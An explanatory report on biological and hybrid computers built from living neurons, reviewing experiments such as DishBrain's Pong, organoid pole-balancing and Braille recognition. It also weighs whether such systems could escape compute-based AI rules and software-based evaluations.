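# Biological and hybrid computing as a possible route to capable AI outside current safety rules

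## What biological and hybrid computers are, and why they raise a safety question

A biological computer is a device in which living cells do part of the information processing. In almost all current work the cells are neurons, which researchers grow from stem cells and keep alive on an electronic chip. The Australian company Cortical Labs began selling one such machine, the CL1, in 2025 at $35,000 a unit, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*. Cortical Labs says a single housing holds the neurons in a nutrient solution, the chip they grow across, the computer that runs the experiment, and a life-support system that can keep the cells alive for up to six months. People without a laboratory can rent time on the company's units and run code on them from a web browser.

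The neurons in a CL1 form a neural culture, a group of neurons grown in a dish, usually as a flat layer. They sit on an electrode array, a chip whose electrodes stimulate the neurons and record their electrical activity. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* that the CL1 has 64 electrodes, 60 of them usable, and about 800,000 neurons. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) used smaller CL1 cultures in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, starting with 200,000 neurons or fewer. In both cases, the neurons outnumber the electrodes by a factor of a thousand or more.

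Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An electrode can detect spikes from nearby cells and can also trigger them with a small current. In the CL1, a computer can exchange information with the culture only by recording these spikes and delivering these currents.

### One signal, from a number to a move and back

Zhou and colleagues, from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, describe a simple task in which a simulated agent looks for food on a six-by-six grid. At each step the agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. Its only information is one number from an odour sensor: −1 if the smell is strongest to the left, 0 if ahead, and +1 if to the right or behind.

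The encoder, the digital step that turns data into stimulation, converts this number into a pulse frequency. It interpolates between a lowest and a highest frequency, and for a sensor that runs from −1 to +1 the rule comes to

F(x) = Fₘᵢₙ + (Fₘₐₓ − Fₘᵢₙ) × (x + 1) / 2.

Limits of 4 and 60 pulses per second were among the settings that worked best. With these limits, a reading of −1 becomes 4 pulses per second, 0 becomes 32 and +1 becomes 60. All the input electrodes sit in the middle of the array and pulse at the same rate, so only the rate indicates the direction of the food.

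*CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cortical Labs, describes how such a request reaches the cells. The experimenter writes a command in the programming language Python, specifying the electrodes, the current and the timing. A driver passes the command to a programmable chip, and if the electrodes are idle, they deliver the first pulse 80 to 120 microseconds later. A typical pulse is a current of about two microamps that flows one way for a fraction of a millisecond, then the other way for the same time.

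Some neurons near the input electrodes then spike and excite or inhibit the cells they connect to, and activity spreads across the culture. Nobody programs this response. It depends on how the cells have wired themselves together and on what they were doing just before, so the same input can produce a different response the next time. Hogan and colleagues specify what the software guarantees about the order and timing of pulses, and they list "deterministic biological responses" among the things it does not guarantee.

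The hardware samples the electrodes 25,000 times a second and records the electrode number and time of each spike it detects. The decoder, the digital step that turns recorded spikes into an output, is very simple in this experiment. Three regions of the array, each at the same distance from the centre, represent the agent's three possible moves. The decoder counts the spikes in each region and compares the counts with the culture's spontaneous activity before the episode. The agent then makes the move represented by the region with the largest relative response.

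In the last step, the culture receives feedback. The simulation scores the move +2 for reaching food, −0.2 for hitting a wall, and otherwise by the change in the strength of the smell. After a positive score, the culture receives five regular bursts of pulses. After a zero or negative score, it receives random pulses, and each electrode has a one-in-three chance of being used. This is called a closed loop, because the cells' output changes the task and the result goes back to the cells. The loop is slow compared with electronics. At the best settings, the input lasts two to four seconds and the feedback twice as long, so each move takes six to twelve seconds.

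The explanation for why regular pulses should work as a reward is theoretical. Schottlender and colleagues base a similar scheme on the free energy principle, the hypothesis that groups of neurons act to reduce uncertainty about their input. If the hypothesis is right, predictable stimulation reinforces whatever the culture has just done, and unpredictable stimulation pushes it to do something else. Experimenters can use the method without knowing whether the hypothesis is true.

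Zhou and colleagues write the whole path as a chain of functions,

yₜ = d(bₜ(e(xₜ))),

where x is the input, e the encoder, b the living culture, d the decoder and y the output. Only b carries a time index, because they hold the encoder and decoder fixed during each trial while the culture changes. That design allows an inference: if the agent gets better at finding food, the improvement must come from the cells. They report that the best-performing configurations did improve over five episodes, while the same electronics with fluid and no neurons stayed far below chance.

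Other experiments relied more on software. Schottlender and colleagues, at Dresden University of Technology, used a CL1 to tell handwritten digits apart. They shrank each image from 28 by 28 pixels to 4 by 4, assigned each of the 16 pixels its own electrode, and encoded brightness as the spacing of pulses within short bursts. Before closing the loop, they recorded the culture's responses to known images and trained a decoder on those recordings. Their best session separated zeros from ones with 95.6 percent accuracy. But a trained decoder is itself a small machine-learning system, so this figure reflects the combined performance of the cells and the software. To measure how much each contributed, researchers need an ablation, a test that removes or scrambles one component and checks how the result changes.

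### Organoids, and a name for the field

The two common forms of living hardware are flat cultures and brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional clusters of neural tissue grown from stem cells. The Swiss company FinalSpark uses organoids, and each of its processing units holds four, according to Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons*. Each organoid is half a millimetre wide and connects to eight electrodes. The company uses dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system, alongside electrical stimulation.

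Organoid intelligence is the research programme that uses brain organoids for computing. Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, after a workshop in February 2022 that also produced a statement of aims, the Baltimore Declaration. They preferred organoids to flat cultures largely for anatomical reasons. Cells in an organoid are about as densely packed as cells in a brain, many of the nerve fibres have an insulating sheath, and researchers can add more of the supporting cells that take part in learning. But their own organoids were small, with fewer than 100,000 cells, which they estimated to be roughly one three-millionth of a human brain. They set a target of 10 million cells.

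The 2023 article was a plan for a field that barely existed. Smirnova and colleagues knew of no one who had yet used a brain organoid as a learning system. Nerlich (2024), in *Organoid Intelligence*, a blog post on the history of the term, found 20 papers on the subject by October 2024 and suspected that talk of "living computers" went beyond what the research had achieved. Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, use their title as a rival term for any closed-loop system in which living neurons process information for a task, and include organoids only when they are part of such a loop.

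### Living tissue, imitation neurons and hybrids

Unlike these machines, a neuromorphic chip has no living parts. It is an electronic chip modelled on neurons, and the two are easy to confuse because engineers describe both in terms of neurons, synapses and spikes. A neuromorphic chip usually computes with spikes and keeps memory next to the processing, whereas an ordinary computer moves data back and forth between them. Its circuits are mostly active only when a spike arrives, which saves power. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth are examples. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) sorts the fields in this area by a single criterion, whether they use living neural cells.

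Engineers can train a network of artificial spiking neurons on ordinary computers and then load its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, onto a neuromorphic chip. They can also save the weights in a file and load them again elsewhere. A neural culture has no such file, because whatever it has learned is held in the physical state of one dish of cells and is lost when the cells die.

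In a hybrid system, living neurons and electronic hardware both contribute to the result. Every biological computer described here needs electronics to get data in and out, so the boundary between biological and hybrid is a matter of degree. The food-seeking agent relies mostly on its neurons, because its encoder is fixed and its output is read by counting spikes. The digit reader relies more on electronics, because its decoder is trained. If a machine fed a culture's spikes into a large artificial neural network, almost all of its ability could come from the digital part.

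DNA computing and whole-brain emulation are separate subjects from the biological and hybrid computing covered here. DNA computing uses reactions between molecules and involves no neurons, while whole-brain emulation would simulate a brain in software on conventional computers.

### What AI rules measure

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its weights through an enormous number of small calculations. Each calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training computation is the total number of these operations, and a compute threshold is an amount above which legal duties begin. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026), a paper on regulating brain-inspired AI, cites thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in a since-revoked US executive order.

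Governments count the arithmetic operations used to train a model as a proxy for its capability and risk, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains. This proxy is convenient because a threshold can trigger a risk assessment before a training run starts, and developers who stay below it avoid the heavier duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the measure as only an "initial filter". Finding out what a model can do or tends to do requires a model evaluation, a test that developers and governments use to decide on safeguards.

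Living neurons process information through analogue, chemical and partly random events, and Zhou and colleagues argue that floating-point measures cannot apply to them. They are also hard to evaluate. According to *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, current frameworks assume that developers can inspect a model's inner workings and that its weights stay fixed and can be recorded. But a culture of neurons keeps changing during a test, and an evaluator cannot copy it to test again.

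### The argument

From these facts one can build a worry about AI safety. It has four premises.

1. Biological or hybrid computers could become capable enough to cause the kinds of harm that AI rules exist to prevent.
2. Some company, laboratory or government could build them at a useful scale.
3. Existing laws and hardware controls would not reach them, because those rules count training computation or restrict particular chips.
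4. Model evaluations would fail on them, because evaluators designed the tests for software.

The full worry depends on all four premises. If each had an even chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 6 percent. These odds are only an illustration of why finding a gap in the law is not enough. A statute may well fail to mention a dish of neurons, but if the dish can only steer an agent towards food on a small grid, the omission does not matter for AI safety, though it may matter for the ethics of using human tissue.

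The evidence is thinnest on capability. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reported that when Cortical Labs had 200,000 neurons play the video game, their character moved clumsily and died often. Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, judge present organoids vastly inferior to conventional processors in processing power, and expect them to stay so until someone can grow more developed ones. There is at least commercial movement on scale. Besides the CL1 and FinalSpark's rental service, NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school of the National University of Singapore, has announced a prototype "biological data center" with Cortical Labs and the company DayOne. The prototype shows that someone is willing to put many such units together, but not whether together they can do anything that one of them cannot.

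The premises are also in tension. The quickest way to make a hybrid system more capable is probably to attach a larger artificial neural network, and training that network takes floating-point operations on conventional chips, which regulators already count. So the hybrids most likely to become capable soon are also the ones most likely to fall under existing rules. The case that a system would fall outside those rules is strongest when living tissue does most of the computing, but those systems are the furthest from being capable.

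AI on conventional silicon is already highly capable, and nothing built from living neurons comes close to it, so the question is whether biology offers a second route to capable AI. Such a route could matter even if it were slower and worse, because a developer who could not buy advanced chips, or did not want to report a training run, might have reason to take it.

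## What living neurons have learned in closed-loop experiments

Learning here means that the cells themselves change while the encoder and decoder stay fixed, and that the change improves performance on the task. A machine with neurons in it can also improve for reasons that don't count as learning. Engineers may have retrained the software that reads the cells or picked better electrodes, or the cells may have become more active overall. Zhou and colleagues similarly reserve "learning" for adaptation in the culture and use "training" for the algorithmic adjustment of artificial networks.

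A change in the cells does not by itself show that they have learned. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) stimulated two organoids repeatedly over a week and left a third, of the same age, unstimulated until day 7. That day the third organoid responded across about 93 percent of the electrodes, and the other two across about 10 percent. The pulses had altered the tissue a great deal, although there was no task or feedback. The study was small, but the same effect could occur in any experiment that stimulates neurons for hours.

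Lifeless material can also appear to learn. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a December 2024 preprint by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, cites work in which a cell-free, water-rich gel (a hydrogel) improved at the video game Pong after researchers wired it into the game. Experiments on neurons therefore need controls that run the same electronics without the cells or without the feedback.

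By this definition, at most 3.7 percentage points of the Dresden digit reader's 95.6 percent accuracy count as learning by the cells. Schottlender and colleagues left their trained decoder unchanged once feedback began, and accuracy in their best configuration then rose from 91.9 to 95.6 percent. That was the best result from 55 sessions with one encoding method, all on a single culture. With every other encoding method, accuracy fell once feedback began, in one case from 85.9 to 62.1 percent, where guessing would give 50. A plausible reason is that the culture's responses drifted away from those used to train the decoder. With four digits instead of two, accuracy dropped to 50.6 percent, about twice the rate of guessing.

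### Early robots and simulated aircraft

Researchers were connecting cultures of neurons to machines long before anyone sold a biological computer. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the neuroengineer Steve Potter and his co-workers, who let a culture steer a simulated animal, or "animat", and sent its sensory input back to the cells as electrical pulses. Other groups used rat neurons to drive small robots and to control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft.

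Many early closed-loop experiments showed control without learning. In *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008) reviewed the earlier systems and found that some had no defined goal, while others avoided obstacles or followed objects in a fixed way that never improved. In one experiment, a lamprey's brainstem steered a mobile robot, and the experimenters made the sensors on one side more sensitive than those on the other. The tissue's behaviour changed unpredictably over the long term.

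A simpler experiment by Shahaf and Marom comes closer to the definition. They stimulated a culture repeatedly through one electrode and stopped as soon as a chosen electrode recorded the response they wanted. The response at that electrode grew stronger. This is a very limited kind of learning, since the procedure could only increase one response.

Chao and colleagues developed a method for teaching several responses at once, using a simulated network of 1,000 neurons. Their software held a pool of 660 stimulation patterns for each quadrant of the animat's world. It added a copy of a pattern to the pool if the pattern improved the animat's movement, and removed the pattern if it made the movement worse. The network learned to bring the animat to the centre and keep it there. Robbins and colleagues later used a similar idea on living organoids, with software searching for pulses that move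 a network toward the desired behaviour.

### Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues from Cortical Labs and several universities ran the experiment that made the field famous, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022). They grew human or mouse cortical neurons on an electrode array and connected them to a simplified Pong, naming the system DishBrain. Each culture had about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the work.

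Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture. The ball's height determined which electrodes pulsed, and its distance determined the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 per second. Activity in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The feedback was based on the free energy principle, as in the later studies at Dresden and Cortical Labs.

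The main comparison covered 399 sessions. Nine mouse cultures and eleven human cultures played the game. The controls were arrays with fluid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a software version driven by random noise. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the next fifteen. Average rally length rose significantly only in the cultures that received information about the ball, and in the later period these human and mouse cultures both outperformed every control. More paddle movement cannot explain this, because the noise-driven version moved its paddle most and played no better than the other controls.

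The effect was statistically strong, but the standard of play was low. The study defined a "long rally" as more than three hits in a row, and even in the later period the human cultures did not do significantly better on this measure than the fluid-only arrays or the cultures without ball information. The human cells had also performed worse than the controls in the first five minutes, so part of their improvement was catching up.

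A further 486 sessions compared three feedback conditions. Some cultures received the usual stimulation after hits and misses, others received silence instead, and for the rest the ball kept bouncing after a miss. Only the usual stimulation produced a significant improvement within a session. This is good evidence that the consequences of play mattered, and not just the information about the ball. But the improvement did not build up from day to day, as performance in the later part of the sessions showed no significant change across three days of testing.

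DishBrain learned by the definition used here. The electrode layout stayed the same during play, and neither fluid nor a non-neural cell line produced the effect. However, during pilot work the team began weighting the motor regions by their activity to compensate for uneven cultures, so the decoder adapted somewhat to the cells.

Most of the public argument was about the word "sentience" in the title. Kagan and colleagues used it to mean "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, but many readers take it to mean a capacity to feel. The paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids the term because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad.

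Thirty scientists objected in the journal that published the study. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) contrasted the favourable press coverage with what they called a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". Kagan's group replied that they had taken care not to oversell the work, agreed that accurate communication matters, and invited other researchers to help settle on a shared vocabulary. In a milder comment circulated by the Science Media Centre when the study appeared, an outside commentator praised the experiment and described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". The critics had a point about the study's title, since a definition of sentience that covers any adaptive response to input gives no reason to think that the cultures felt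 anything. But the choice of word does not affect the evidence on rally length.

### Balancing a pole

Engineers have long used the cart-pole task to test control systems. A controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, and even a short lapse ends the attempt. In a 2026 study in *Cell Reports*, Robbins and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave the task to brain organoids grown from mouse stem cells.

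The experimenters first mapped each organoid by locating likely neurons from their spontaneous spikes, stimulating each one 50 times, and recording which others responded. From this map they chose two neurons to receive the angle of the pole, two to control the force on the cart, and five to twelve others for training. The rate of stimulation encoded the angle. Spikes from the two control neurons set a force of up to 10 newtons in either direction. An attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees.

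The organoid received no training signal while it was balancing the pole. When an attempt ended, the software compared the average balancing time over the last five attempts with the average over the last twenty. If the recent average was lower, the software sent a brief pattern of pulses to some of the training neurons. The experimenters compared three conditions:

- With no signal, the organoid simply started the next attempt.
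- With random signals, the software stimulated five training neurons in random order.
- With adaptive signals, it stimulated a pair of neurons chosen by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and comes to favour those that have led to better results.

Each training cycle lasted about 15 minutes, followed by 45 minutes of rest. Robbins and colleagues called a cycle proficient if the 90th-percentile attempt lasted more than 20.5 seconds, a threshold they set from the top 1 percent of a random software controller's results. Across 16 organoids and 38 experiments, 2.3 percent of cycles were proficient with no signal, 4.4 percent with random signals and 22.8 percent with adaptive signals. In one experiment, balancing time rose from a baseline of about 10 seconds to more than 60.

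UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) gives success rates of 46 percent for adaptive training and 4.5 percent for random training. The preprint has nearly identical figures, but they come from different designs: the 4.4 percent rate is from experiments that alternated between conditions, and the rate of about 45 percent is from separate experiments that used adaptive training in every cycle. The like-for-like comparison is 22.8 percent against 4.4 percent, a fivefold difference instead of a tenfold one. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the random signals used five neurons and the adaptive signals used two.

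The choice of neurons also affected the overall success rate. If an organoid never balanced the pole for more than 10 seconds in its first cycle, the experimenters chose different input and output neurons. The strength of the direct connections measured beforehand accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in best performance between experiments, so a good part of the success came from finding a suitable circuit before training began. Selection does not explain the gap between adaptive and random signals in the alternating experiments, because the same organoids received both.

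UC Santa Cruz reports that performance returned to baseline after the 45-minute rest. David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, suggested that lasting improvement may need more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several brain regions.

It is also unclear how much of the memory was in the tissue. The reinforcement-learning software tracked the value of each training pattern over a whole experiment, so in the continuous runs it may have kept useful information that the organoid had lost. Robbins and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the organoids had long-lasting states in which they adapted more easily. Resetting the software between cycles would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the cells changed within a cycle in ways that helped with the task, so the study meets the definition for periods of about 15 minutes.

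The same group has since used human tissue in a public demonstration. Visitors watched an organoid that had been connected to the pole game for about half an hour (UC Santa Cruz, 2026). The demonstration has no published success rates or controls. Haussler has said that the group's goal is to study the brain and treat neurological disease, "not to replace robotic controllers and other kinds of computers".

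### Finding food on a grid

The largest experiment so far is the food-seeking task of Zhou and colleagues. Earlier teams had mostly chosen their stimulation settings by judgement. Zhou and colleagues varied six settings: the lowest and highest pulse frequency, the current, the width of each pulse, and two that control the pace of the task. With three or four values for each, there were 1,296 combinations.

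The researchers screened the combinations on 16 cultures, using games of 30 moves. The best 64 went on to a second stage with ten other cultures. Five played one unbroken game of 150 moves, and the other five played five episodes of 30 moves with two-minute rests. The programme took about 4,000 hours and ended with 12 combinations that consistently improved on the baselines. The maximum pulse frequency setting made the most difference, and moderate values of 40 to 60 pulses per second worked best.

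For comparison, they trained a deep Q-network, an artificial neural network that estimates the future reward from each possible move. It had one hidden layer of eight units, and they tuned it by testing about 9,500 configurations. Given the same number of moves, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the network in the unbroken game and 1.25 times as much in the five-episode version. These cultures scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much as a baseline that replayed spontaneous activity from a culture.

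With up to 1,000 episodes of practice instead of five, the software improved until it levelled off at about 75 percent of the maximum possible score. It needed at least 20 episodes to match what the cultures had reached after five. Zhou and colleagues think the cultures had not reached their limit by then either, so nobody knows where they would have levelled off.

This is an advantage over that particular program when experience is scarce, but it is weaker evidence about software in general. The task has three sensor readings and three moves, so a program could store its estimates in a table with nine entries and might learn very quickly. Zhou and colleagues left out table-based and rule-based methods because they wanted a comparison with a learning neural network. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a culture learns this task faster than the simplest suitable program.

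#### Did the cells do the learning?

The electronics probably can't solve the task alone. The input electrodes all pulse together and are equally far from the three output regions, so something between the inputs and outputs has to convert differences in pulse rate into differences in where activity occurs. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues counted how often the culture made the correct move for the current sensor reading. Choosing randomly among the three moves would be correct 33 percent of the time.

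| Percentage of correct moves | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of settings | 39 | 33 | 36 | 39 | 53 |
| Top 5% of settings | 37 | 36 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Top 10% of settings | 35 | 35 | 36 | 38 | 42 |
| Bottom 1% of settings | 21 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Top 1%, output regions shuffled | 32 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| Fluid without neurons | 7 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

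For the no-cells control, the researchers played the game with matching settings on arrays that held only fluid. The share of correct moves stayed near 10 percent, which rules out stimulation current leaking across the chip and triggering the right output. Random guessing would score 33 percent, however, so the fluid-only result doesn't match random play and is little guide to how well an untrained culture might do by luck.

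For the permuted control, Zhou and colleagues took the recordings from the best runs and reassigned the three output regions to the wrong moves. The upward trend disappeared when they averaged over the five wrong assignments. So the result depended on where in the culture the spikes occurred, and a general rise in activity could not have produced it.

One of the wrong assignments swapped left and right but kept the forward region in place, and correct moves still rose from 33 to 41 percent. Most of what the cultures learned was when to go forward. The true assignment reached 53 percent in the last episode, so learning when to go left or right also contributed, but less.

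#### The effect of picking the best

The rise from 39 to 53 percent describes the top 1 percent of settings, which were chosen because they performed well. Selecting settings by their results exaggerates how good they are. If a thousand people guessed their way through a multiple-choice exam, the ten best papers would have respectable marks, but those marks would fall back to chance if the examiner re-marked the papers with a scrambled answer key. The permuted control works like the scrambled key, so it cannot by itself rule out lucky selection.

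Several facts suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation. Selecting for a high total score should raise scores in all five episodes by similar amounts, but the improvement came in the later episodes. The top 5 and top 10 percent also improved, to 44 and 42 percent. Zhou and colleagues shortlisted the 64 settings using one set of cultures and saw learning again in another.

But the top 1 percent is a small group. Its share of correct moves fell after the first episode, was back at 39 percent in the fourth and jumped to 53 percent in the fifth. A few unusually good final episodes could both put a setting in the top group and account for much of the rise. The top 10 percent, which gained seven percentage points, probably gives a better idea of what a good setting achieves. A stronger test would fix the 12 final settings in advance, run them on new cultures and report every run.

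The food also appeared in the same sequence of places in every episode, so the experiment did not test whether a culture that had improved on one layout would do well on another. The rest between trials was as short as the rest between episodes, so effects of earlier stimulation may have carried over. Zhou and colleagues also avoid calling the improvement memory, because their framework does not yet define the term. On balance, the cells very probably did learn, in the sense used here, but less than the headline numbers suggest, and nobody has measured how long the learning lasts.

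### How far this is from general capability

The correct policy for the grid task is to turn left if the smell is to the left, go forward if it is ahead, and turn right otherwise. A programmer could write this in three lines of code. After researchers chose among 1,296 stimulation settings, the best cultures followed the policy about half the time.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the gap. If the three sensor readings are equally common, each one carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a culture makes the correct move with probability p and its errors fall evenly on the other two moves, its choice conveys

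I = log₂ 3 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/2)

bits about the reading. For p = 0.53 this comes to about 0.12 bits, less than a tenth of what the sensor supplied. The real readings were probably not equally common, so the figure is only a guide, but no reasonable correction would make it large.

The other tasks are harder in some ways but similar in scale. Pong requires predicting where a ball will arrive, and balancing a pole requires continuous correction, but each task has only a few inputs and one quantity to control. When the DishBrain study appeared in 2022, Scientific American pointed out that Google DeepMind's software had mastered Pong many years earlier and had moved on to StarCraft II, a far more complicated strategy game.

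A generally capable system would also have to keep what it learns, add new skills without losing old ones, and apply them in unfamiliar situations. The pole-balancing organoids lost their gains within an hour, and the Pong cultures' gains did not accumulate over three days. None of the three teams trained a culture on one task and then tested it on another. Better-known demonstrations that look closer to useful ability, such as playing Doom or recognising Braille letters, combine the cells with trained software, which makes it much harder to tell what the cells contributed.

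## Systems in which living tissue is one part of a trained digital pipeline

Living tissue can play three roles in a system that also contains trained software. In the Pong and food-seeking experiments, the tissue itself learned. In most hybrid systems, the tissue only transforms signals. Engineers stimulate the cells, record their responses, and train software to sort the recordings. The cells need not change. Some developers only study the tissue. They record how neurons respond, write software that imitates some feature of the response, and sell a product that contains no cells.

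Suppose a headline reports that a system built with neurons recognises 80 percent of spoken words. If the tissue learned the task, the score measures the tissue's ability. If the tissue transformed signals for the software, the score measures the cells and software together, and the software might do just as well if retrained without the cells. If the developers only studied the tissue, the score measures the performance of an ordinary computer program.

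### Reservoir computing

The usual method for computing with unchanging tissue is reservoir computing, which passes inputs through a fixed, complex system, called the reservoir, and trains only a simple readout of its response. McAllister, Wade and colleagues point out that this avoids backpropagation, the computationally demanding procedure developers normally use to adjust every connection in a network. The method suits living neurons because nobody can directly set the strength of the synapses in a culture.

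A toy example with invented numbers shows what a reservoir can add. Two stimulation electrodes, left and right, are each on or off, and the system must output "yes" only when exactly one is on. A linear readout multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold solves this task from the raw inputs. Each weight must exceed the threshold so that either electrode alone produces a "yes", and the threshold can't be negative, or the readout would output "yes" when both are off. The two weights together then also exceed the threshold, so the readout wrongly outputs "yes" when both electrodes are on.

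The pulses now pass through a culture, and the system counts the spikes at two recording electrodes, A and B. Cells near A respond to any stimulation, while cells near B respond only when pulses from both sides arrive together.

| Left | Right | Spikes at A | Spikes at B | A − 2B | Above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| on | off | 4 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| off | on | 5 | 0 | 5 | yes |
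| on | on | 8 | 5 | −2 | no |

Training consists of finding the weights 1 and −2 and the threshold 2, which make all four answers correct. The culture learned nothing, but it happened to respond to combined inputs in a way that simple addition cannot reproduce, and the readout used that response. A programmer could get the same effect by giving the readout one more input, the product of left and right.

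The example also shows how such a system can fail. If the response at B weakens from five spikes to two, the last row becomes 8 − 4 = 4 and the answer is wrong, even though the software is unchanged.

In *Computing with Living Neurons*, Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026) saw this deterioration in real cultures. They grew neurons from mouse stem cells, made them sensitive to blue light, and showed them ten patterns of one to ten flashes. They trained a linear readout for an hour on 3,600 labelled presentations, then held it fixed and tested the cultures for 12 hours. Early on, the best type of culture averaged about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing, and the best individual samples reached nearly 95 percent. After about two hours, accuracy fell markedly in all the cultures. A basic digital circuit can count flashes without error, so the experiment tests how faithfully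 tissue preserves a signal rather than its ability to solve hard problems.

Results also depend heavily on the individual culture. Artificial reservoirs vary widely with their random starting connections, as McAllister and colleagues note, and living ones vary even when prepared identically. Kim and colleagues sorted more than 500 recordings into four types by their spontaneous activity, and the best-performing type made up 44 percent of them. Regular low-power light pulses steadied the activity and improved both accuracy and working life by roughly 300 percent over the plain method.

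The researchers also adapted the readout from a trained culture to a second culture with similar dynamics, which cut the second culture's training time by 80 percent. They call this "knowledge transplant", though it transfers a set of digital weights. A reservoir system therefore partly avoids losing what it has learned when the culture dies, because most of that learning is stored in those weights.

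Other groups have applied the method to images. Iannello, Ciampi and colleagues (2025), in *From Neural Activity to Computation*, used cultured neurons as a reservoir to classify digits. Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing*, used an array that stimulates and records through hundreds of channels.

### From voices to Braille

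In 2023, lead author Cai, Feng Guo of Indiana University Bloomington and their colleagues applied reservoir computing to brain organoids in a system they named Brainoware. They converted 240 recordings of eight men pronouncing Japanese vowels into electrical pulses and fed them to the system. According to ScienceAlert's *Scientists built a functional computer with human brain tissue*, the input and output layers were ordinary hardware, which the team had to train to work with the organoid. After two days the system identified the speaker with 78 percent accuracy.

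A review of organoid technology, *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, gives the starting accuracy as about 51 percent. The 78 percent is a score for organoid and software together, but the rise might partly reflect a change in the tissue. *Repetitive training enhances the pattern recognition capability of cultured neural networks* describes the organoid's training as unsupervised, meaning the cells received stimulation but no signal about right and wrong answers. The same study found that repeated stimulation of flat cultures made their responses easier for a simple statistical model to tell apart, so a living reservoir can change through stimulation alone.

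A later study of Braille letters, a 2025 preprint that appeared in a journal in October 2026, includes a comparison that makes the tissue's contribution much clearer. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026), in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, had a robot arm slide a soft touch sensor across 26 raised letters at five depths, ten times each, for 1,300 recordings. They divided the sensor's surface into eight regions and assigned one electrode to each. Four features of the touch signal in each region set four properties of the stimulation:

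- The amount of sensor activity set the number of pulses, from 4 to 10.
- The time between the first and last activity set the length of each phase of a pulse, from 50 to 300 microseconds.
- The moment of peak activity set the delay before the first pulse, up to 4 milliseconds.
- The unevenness of the activity over time set the current, from 4 to 20 microamps.

The researchers sent the pulses to organoids they rented remotely from FinalSpark. For each letter, they counted the spikes at an organoid's eight electrodes over half a second. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard program for sorting data into categories, to identify the letter from those eight counts. Accuracy with a single organoid ranged from 57 to 67 percent and averaged 61 percent, compared with just under 4 percent for guessing. Combining the counts from three organoids raised accuracy to 83 percent.

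The journal's news item, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), says scientists aren't sure why three organoids did better than one. Liu and colleagues suspect that differently wired organoids give partly complementary responses. A simpler possibility is that 24 noisy measurements are better than eight. Combining recordings from one organoid stimulated three times with each letter would help distinguish the two explanations.

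In the more telling comparison, Liu and colleagues left out the organoids and gave the same type of program the 32 stimulation settings directly, four for each electrode. It named 82 percent of the letters correctly, so almost everything the classifier needed was already in the pulses. The organoids could not have added information about which letter the sensor had touched, since the pulses were their only source of it. At best they could have rearranged that information into a form that is easier for a simple program to use, as in the toy example, but a gain of one percentage point is little evidence that they did.

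Liu and colleagues rest their case for the organoids on noise. They corrupted half of the channels in four ways and compared the accuracy of the two versions:

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Missing data | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organoids | 83 | 83 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Stimulation settings only | 82 | 55 | 67 | 59 | 65 |

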